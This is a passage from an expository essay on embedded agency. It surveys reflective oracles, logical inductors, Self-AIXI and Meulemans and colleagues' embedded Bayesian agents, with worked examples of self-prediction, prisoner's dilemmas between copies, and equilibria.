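The guarantee requires the truth to have some weight, however small, a condition the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer called a grain of truth. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, explain why AIXI fails to meet it when the environment contains another AIXI. AIXI's hypotheses cover every environment whose probabilities some program can approximate from below, with estimates that never fall. AIXI's predictions can be approximated this way, but its choices can't, because choosing requires knowing which act has the higher value, and rising estimates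 of two values may never show which is higher. An environment containing a second AIXI is therefore not among the first one's hypotheses, so neither is guaranteed to learn to predict the other.

Adding the missing agent to the list of hypotheses does not help. If the first agent adds the second agent's policy, its beliefs change, and its best policy may change too. The second agent then has to add this new policy, which may change the second agent's best policy, and so on. The agents need a list that already contains the best policies of agents who use that list. Such a list is a fixed point, like a forecast that stays true after publication, except that the fixed point here is a set of hypotheses.

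### An oracle that may toss a coin

A halting oracle does not solve this problem. It can predict ordinary programs, but in general not programs that use the oracle themselves. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, define a different imaginary device, which answers questions about programs that have access to the same device. A query consists of a program M, which may toss coins but always ends by returning 0 or 1, and a probability p. A reflective oracle obeys two rules:

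- If M returns 1 with probability above p, the oracle returns 1.
- If M returns 1 with probability below p, the oracle returns 0.

If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may return either number at random. Each call is independent of the others, even when the query is the same.

The obvious way to attack such a device is to write a program that does the opposite of what the oracle returns about it:

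```
def liar():
    return 1 - oracle(liar, 0.5)
```

Let x be the probability that the oracle returns 1 to this query, so that liar() returns 1 with probability 1 − x. If 1 − x were above 0.5, the oracle would always return 1, making 1 − x equal to 0, which is a contradiction. If 1 − x were below 0.5, the oracle would always return 0, making 1 − x equal to 1, which is also a contradiction. So both probabilities must be 0.5, which the rules allow. If the program used 0.3 instead of 0.5, it would return 1 with probability 0.3 and the oracle would return 1 with probability 0.7.

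On every run, liar() still does the opposite of the answer it gets. The answer is about the program's probability of returning 1, not the result of that run, so this is not a contradiction. The diagonal argument fails because one of its four premises, that a prediction of the act exists beforehand, is false here. Any percentage shown to Bob the rebel will be wrong. But if he could learn only a reflective oracle's answer to whether his probability of acting is above 50%, he would act half the time, and the oracle would be right about him.

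Fallenstein and colleagues prove that there is an oracle that obeys the rules for all queries at once. They also give a more elementary proof for suitable finite sets of queries. They construct a game in which some players' strategies serve as the oracle's answering probabilities, and any Nash equilibrium of the game yields an oracle that obeys the rules for those queries.

### Games between programs with the same oracle

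The oracle also lets an agent choose without simulating anyone. Suppose the world pays $20 for act 0 and $15 for act 1, which the agent values at 1 and 0.75. Fallenstein and colleagues have the agent describe a program that works out what each act would lead to and then returns 1 with this probability:

(value of act 1 − value of act 0 + 1) / 2 = (0.75 − 1 + 1) / 2 = 0.375

The agent submits this program to the oracle with a threshold of 0.5 and does whichever act the oracle returns. Since 0.375 is below 0.5, it does act 0. The world may contain other agents of the same kind, whose queries refer back to this agent. This does not cause an endless loop, because each agent calls the oracle once and stops.

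When several such agents meet, they play a Nash equilibrium, and every Nash equilibrium of the game corresponds to some reflective oracle. In matching pennies, each player shows heads half the time, and the randomness comes from the oracle. The other players are part of the world program, so nobody has to list them separately. These are causal agents, so each evaluates its options by changing its own action and holding the rest of the world program fixed. Two copies in a prisoner's dilemma therefore both defect, even though the oracle lets them predict each other perfectly.

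No computer can be a reflective oracle, but *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike et al., 2016) shows that some reflective oracles are limit computable. A function is limit computable if some program produces a series of estimates that converges on the right value. A user can stop the program at any time and take its current estimate, but cannot in general tell how far off it is.

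Leike and colleagues used these oracles to give AIXI a list of hypotheses that includes environments with other agents of the same type. Cole Wyeth, Leike, Hutter and Jessica Taylor later made the construction more rigorous. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes limit-computable strategies that have a grain of truth in any computable game. Some of these strategies converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium even if the players start without knowing the game or each other's strategies.

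### Prices that refer to themselves

Logical inductors, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, handle self-reference without an oracle. A logical inductor is a computable method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. It treats each probability as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true, and revises its prices every day. By definition, no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits by trading at these prices while risking only a limited amount.

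Traders can bet on the statement "today's price for this statement is below 80 cents", which has a new version each day. If the price were reliably 70 cents, the statement would be true and traders would profit by buying. If it were reliably 90 cents, the statement would be false and they would profit by selling. So the price converges to 80 cents. Each day it is above or below that by an amount too small and irregular for the traders to exploit, so to them the statement looks like one that is true 80% of the time. The reflective oracle settles the same kind of paradox with a coin toss, whereas the inductor is deterministic and uses digits of the price that the traders can't predict quickly enough.

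A logical inductor also has prices for statements about its own later prices. In the long run, its current price for a statement approaches the price it expects to give that statement later, since otherwise traders could profit from the difference. This is an approximate version of the Reflection principle that Hájek used to defend act credences. The inductor is computable, but far too slow to use in practice. Its guarantees hold only in the limit, and it provides a way to form beliefs but doesn't specify how to choose.

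### Predicting one's later acts

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses self-prediction to reduce the planning it has to do. AIXI searches for the best plan for the whole future, while Self-AIXI compares only the acts available now and assumes that it will afterwards behave as its model of itself predicts. It keeps two separate lists of hypotheses, one about its environment and one about its own policy. Levi could accept this, because the agent predicts its later choices and not the one it is making.

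The agent's planning gets deeper as its self-model improves. At first it looks one step ahead. Once the self-model has learned this, the agent evaluates each act by predicting that its future self will also look one step ahead, so it effectively looks two steps ahead. The self-model then learns this deeper planning, and so on. Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI under certain assumptions, including that its list of policies contains its own. They did not show how to construct such a list, but Meulemans and colleagues and Wyeth's group have since done so with reflective oracles. Wyeth adds in the post *new paper on reflective oracles and grain of truth problem* that this application suggests an embedded version of AIXI.

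Another assumption is that the self-model's shortfall compared with ideal planning does not get much larger after an act the agent would not normally take. This turned out to be a serious restriction. Catt and colleagues conjectured that the assumption holds for all reasonable sets of hypotheses, but Meulemans and colleagues disproved this by constructing a computable environment in which an agent that always plans a fixed number of steps ahead never learns to choose well, even though it has a grain of truth. They credit Wyeth's *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (2025) with independently pointing out the failure, though without a rigorous proof. The counterexample needs a specially chosen measure of simplicity, so it does not show that Self-AIXI fails under every such measure. An agent that plans further ahead as time goes on avoids the problem.

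Self-AIXI has a model of itself, but like the video game player Alexei, it is outside the world it models. When it acts, it updates its beliefs about its policy but not about the environment.

### One model for the agent and its world

Meulemans and colleagues, most of them at Google, merge the two lists. Each hypothesis in their theory is a universe, which specifies both how the agent acts and how everything else responds. An embedded Bayesian agent has a probability for each universe and updates it after every percept and every act of its own. For instance, suppose an agent is about to play a prisoner's dilemma and considers two universes equally likely:

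| | Agent cooperates | Other player cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Universe 1 | 90% | 90% |
| Universe 2 | 10% | 10% |

Neither player's act influences the other's in either universe. But if the agent cooperates, it is probably in universe 1, and the probability that the other player cooperates is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. If the agent defects, that probability is 18%. With the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, as in Soares and Fallenstein's example, cooperating has an expected payoff of 0.82 × 2 = 1.64, and defecting 0.18 × 3 + 0.82 × 1 = 1.36, so the agent cooperates. Self-AIXI, with the same information on separate lists, would put the other player's chance of cooperating at 50% whatever Self-AIXI itself did. It would value cooperating at 1 and defecting at 2, so it would defect.

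The embedded agent thinks it 50% likely that it will cooperate, so it has an act credence. Levi's strong thesis rules out such credences, but this one does no harm because it cancels out in the way Spohn described. Each act's credence only has to be above zero, which Meulemans and colleagues call a grain of uncertainty. An agent can meet this requirement by including among its hypotheses a universe in which everything happens at random.

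The theory is thus a version of evidential decision theory. Meulemans and colleagues argue that causal decision theory treats an act as an intervention from outside the universe, which makes no sense for an agent that is part of it. They also say that their approach achieves much of what functional decision theory is meant to achieve, without supposing that a computation returns something it does not return. Their agent is uncertain which program it is running, so it can consider each possibility in the ordinary way. This is an advantage, but the two theories still differ in some cases. The agent updates on everything it has seen, so if it met the two glass boxes just once and saw the million, it would take both. Meulemans and colleagues leave functional decision theory aside because it is hard to formalise in their setting.

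### Getting the true universe onto the list

Neither universe in the example is the true one, because the actual agent compares 1.64 with 1.36 and cooperates every time. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the true universe is among the agent's hypotheses, its predictions about the world and its own actions converge on the truth. This holds even if the world keeps changing because other agents are learning too.

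The condition is harder to meet than for AIXI. The true universe contains the agent, and the agent's policy depends on the weights it initially gave its hypotheses. Changing those weights can therefore change the policy, and with it the true universe that the list of hypotheses must contain. Meulemans and colleagues solve this in two ways. One extends earlier work on reflective oracles. The other uses a new predictor, the reflective universal inductor, which averages over programs that can query the predictor itself. They prove that such a predictor exists, but do not know whether there is only one for each set of starting weights.

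| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Answers questions about | any program with access to the oracle | the predictions of one shared predictor |
| Programs that may run forever | the oracle fills in the missing probability arbitrarily | the predictor leaves the missing probability out |
| Starting weights | can differ between agents | the same for all agents |
| How far agents can plan | without limit | a limited number of steps, which can increase |

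The second row concerns programs that do not always return an answer. If a program returns 1 with probability 0.3, returns 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, a reflective oracle may treat the program's probability of returning 1 as any number from 0.3 to 0.5. The authors dislike this because the choice does not depend on how simple the program is.

Both devices are uncomputable, and all the agents in a universe must share one. Meulemans and colleagues describe this as precomputed consistency. The agents never work through "I predict that you predict that I predict", because the device already contains a solution. This shows that mutual prediction is consistent, but not how agents without a common device could achieve it. Any agent that runs on a real computer will probably lack a grain of truth, and Meulemans and colleagues do not know how quickly the benefits disappear as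 the approximation gets worse. They see foundation models, the large models behind current AI agents, as a practical counterpart that also predicts both its own outputs and its inputs. But developers train these models by repeated small adjustments instead of exact Bayesian updating, and it is an open question whether that can produce equally far-sighted predictions.

### Why a preference for simplicity links agent and world

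The agent in the example cooperates because its beliefs about itself and about the other player are linked. Meulemans and colleagues argue that any agent that prefers simple hypotheses will have such links. Suppose the shortest description of a certain player takes 1,000 bits. A universe with two unrelated players of this complexity takes about 2,000 bits to describe. A universe with two copies of one player might take 1,050, since the description can include the program once and add an instruction to run it twice. By the 2^−K rule, this universe starts with 2^950 times the weight of any particular universe with two unrelated players. There are vastly more universes with unrelated players, but the agent still starts by assigning a non-negligible probability to meeting players like itself.

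The authors measure the link by comparing a universe's weight with what it would be if policy and environment were independent. Writing π for the policy and ν for the environment, the measure is:

S = log [ w(π and ν) / (w(π) · w(ν)) ]

This is roughly the number of bits one saves by describing the two together, about 950 in the example with the copies. If the measure is zero for every universe, the embedded agent behaves exactly like one that keeps separate lists.

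The main theorem is that under Solomonoff's weights the measure is nonzero for at least some universes and can be arbitrarily large, depending on the universe. This holds for any programming language used to measure description length. The proof relies on contrived pairs of policy and environment that share a complicated component. A more general version covers any pairs built from shared parts, provided the parts can be recovered from the behavior of the whole. An agent of this kind therefore cannot start out assuming that its actions carry no evidence about the world. The theorem does not establish how strong the evidence is in any particular case.

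The new measure avoids the abrupt changes in advice that MacAskill found in functional decision theory, because it treats similarity as a matter of degree, so the agent's expectations change smoothly. It only partly resolves his doubt about what makes two computations the same, because how similar two programs are still depends on the language used to describe them. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that they have replaced an arbitrary choice of beliefs with an arbitrary choice of language.

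Linked beliefs also help with prediction. An agent that expects similar agents to behave similarly can use its own plans to forecast what others will do in a situation that none of them has faced. Its forecasts are at least as good as those of an agent with separate lists when averaged over all universes according to their starting weights. Its forecasts may be worse in a universe where agent and environment are less alike than the starting weights suggest.

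### Two copies that learn to cooperate

Meulemans and colleagues work through a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two copies that do not know they are copies. The payoffs are again 3, 2, 1 and 0, and each agent cares only about the current round. At the start, each agent assigns probability α to the other having the same policy, and 1 − α to the other having a policy that was drawn independently from the same pool. The agents have the same beliefs and break ties in the same way, so they always make the same move.

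Let c be the probability an agent currently assigns to the other player being its copy. If the other player is a copy, the agent gains 1 by cooperating, because it gets 2 instead of 1. If the other player is independent, the agent loses 1 by cooperating, whatever the other player does. So the agent cooperates when c is above 1/2.

Each round in which both defect makes it more likely that they are copies, because two independent players would sooner or later have made different moves. Let m be the probability that a policy drawn from the pool would have defected in every round so far. Then:

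c = α / (α + (1 − α) · m)

Suppose α is 10%, and m falls from 1 to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 over the first three rounds:

| Rounds played | m | Probability of a copy | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% | defect |
| 1 | 0.4 | 22% | defect |
| 2 | 0.2 | 36% | defect |
| 3 | 0.1 | 53% | cooperate |

Both agents cooperate from the fourth round on. The policy "defect three times, then always cooperate" is in the pool, so the agents have a grain of truth and each learns what the other will do.

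The outcome depends entirely on the starting beliefs. If policies that would keep defecting forever make up a fifth of the pool by weight, m never falls below 0.2. An agent that starts out 10% confident that the other is a copy then never gets above 36%, and both defect in every round. In general, the copies end up cooperating only if α is more than m/(1 + m), where m is its long-run limit. Meulemans and colleagues appeal to simplicity to justify a high α. That is reasonable for agents with no other information, but two exact copies can still fail to cooperate just because each thought copies unlikely.

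### Equilibria that depend on untaken acts

Kalai and Lehrer proved that Bayesian players with separate beliefs about themselves and others approach a Nash equilibrium in repeated games, if their beliefs contain a grain of truth. Embedded agents instead approach what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs and those beliefs correctly predict what actually happens. Mutual cooperation between the twins can be a subjective embedded equilibrium, although it is not a Nash equilibrium.

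The agent needs beliefs about acts it never takes, and what actually happens cannot confirm or refute those beliefs. Like Spohn's dependency equilibria, the definition handles this by giving such acts a small probability and letting it shrink to zero. Suppose a player is nearly certain that both players will cooperate and gives the remaining probability, ε, to both defecting. Given that she defects, she expects the other to defect as well, so she prefers cooperating, which is worth 2, to defecting, which is worth 1. If she instead gives ε to defecting while the other cooperates, she expects 3 from defecting and prefers that. As ε shrinks to zero, the probability of mutual cooperation approaches 1 under both beliefs, but only the first belief supports cooperation.

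Meulemans and colleagues therefore define a stricter concept, the embedded equilibrium, in which all players use the same rule to evaluate acts that nobody takes. The rule is a probability distribution over the universes that the situation allows. For example, if a designer has ensured that two players are always copies, a player who considers defecting must assume that the other would defect too, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. If the rule holds everyone else's policy fixed, the result is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. Agents that start with identical beliefs approach an embedded equilibrium in repeated games. For other agents, someone still has to decide which policies vary together, just as someone had to choose which calls in a world program to replace with x.

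Agents can also come to cooperate because of a false belief. If an agent with separate lists has to learn the payoffs from experience, its hypotheses may include an environment that instantly copies whatever it does. If two such agents give this environment enough initial weight, they end up cooperating under the same condition on α as the embedded copies. Each falsely believes that its cooperation causes the other's, and neither ever observes anything that contradicts this belief. Meulemans and colleagues consider a high weight on such an environment harder to justify than a high weight on meeting a copy. That is debatable for an agent that does not already know that both players move at once, since "return the same act" is a very short program.

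Once agents have to learn their rewards, the subjective equilibrium concept excludes almost nothing. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any environment and any deterministic policies, however bad, some beliefs make those policies an equilibrium. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 0.5 a day by staying in a room and would receive 0.9 outside, but is 99% sure that leaving would reduce its rewards to zero forever. It stays, so all its predictions about what it will experience are correct, and it never learns that it is wrong about leaving.

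Embedded agents are especially prone to this mistake because they treat an act as evidence about the universe. The robot may think that only robots in terrible universes leave, so leaving looks bad even if it has no opinion about the effects of going outside. Demski and Garrabrant's agent makes the same mistake about the path it would take only after a cosmic ray hit it. An embedded agent can also make the opposite mistake, as in Drescher's example of the actions worth 6 and 7. If it chooses well in most of the universes it considers, then supposing that it chooses an act is some evidence that the act is good. The formula doesn't block either inference. Only experience can correct them, and an agent gains no experience of acts it never takes.

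A broad set of hypotheses gives an agent some reason to explore, because what it learns may increase its later rewards, but earlier work on AIXI found that this is often not enough. In Thompson sampling, a stronger method, the agent occasionally samples a hypothesis according to its current probability and acts for a while as if it were true. AIXI-like agents that explore actively can eventually learn to act optimally in any environment included in their hypotheses. But random exploration may destroy the agent or leave it unable to affect anything, and every policy then counts as optimal. Meulemans and colleagues regard safe exploration for embedded agents as an open problem.
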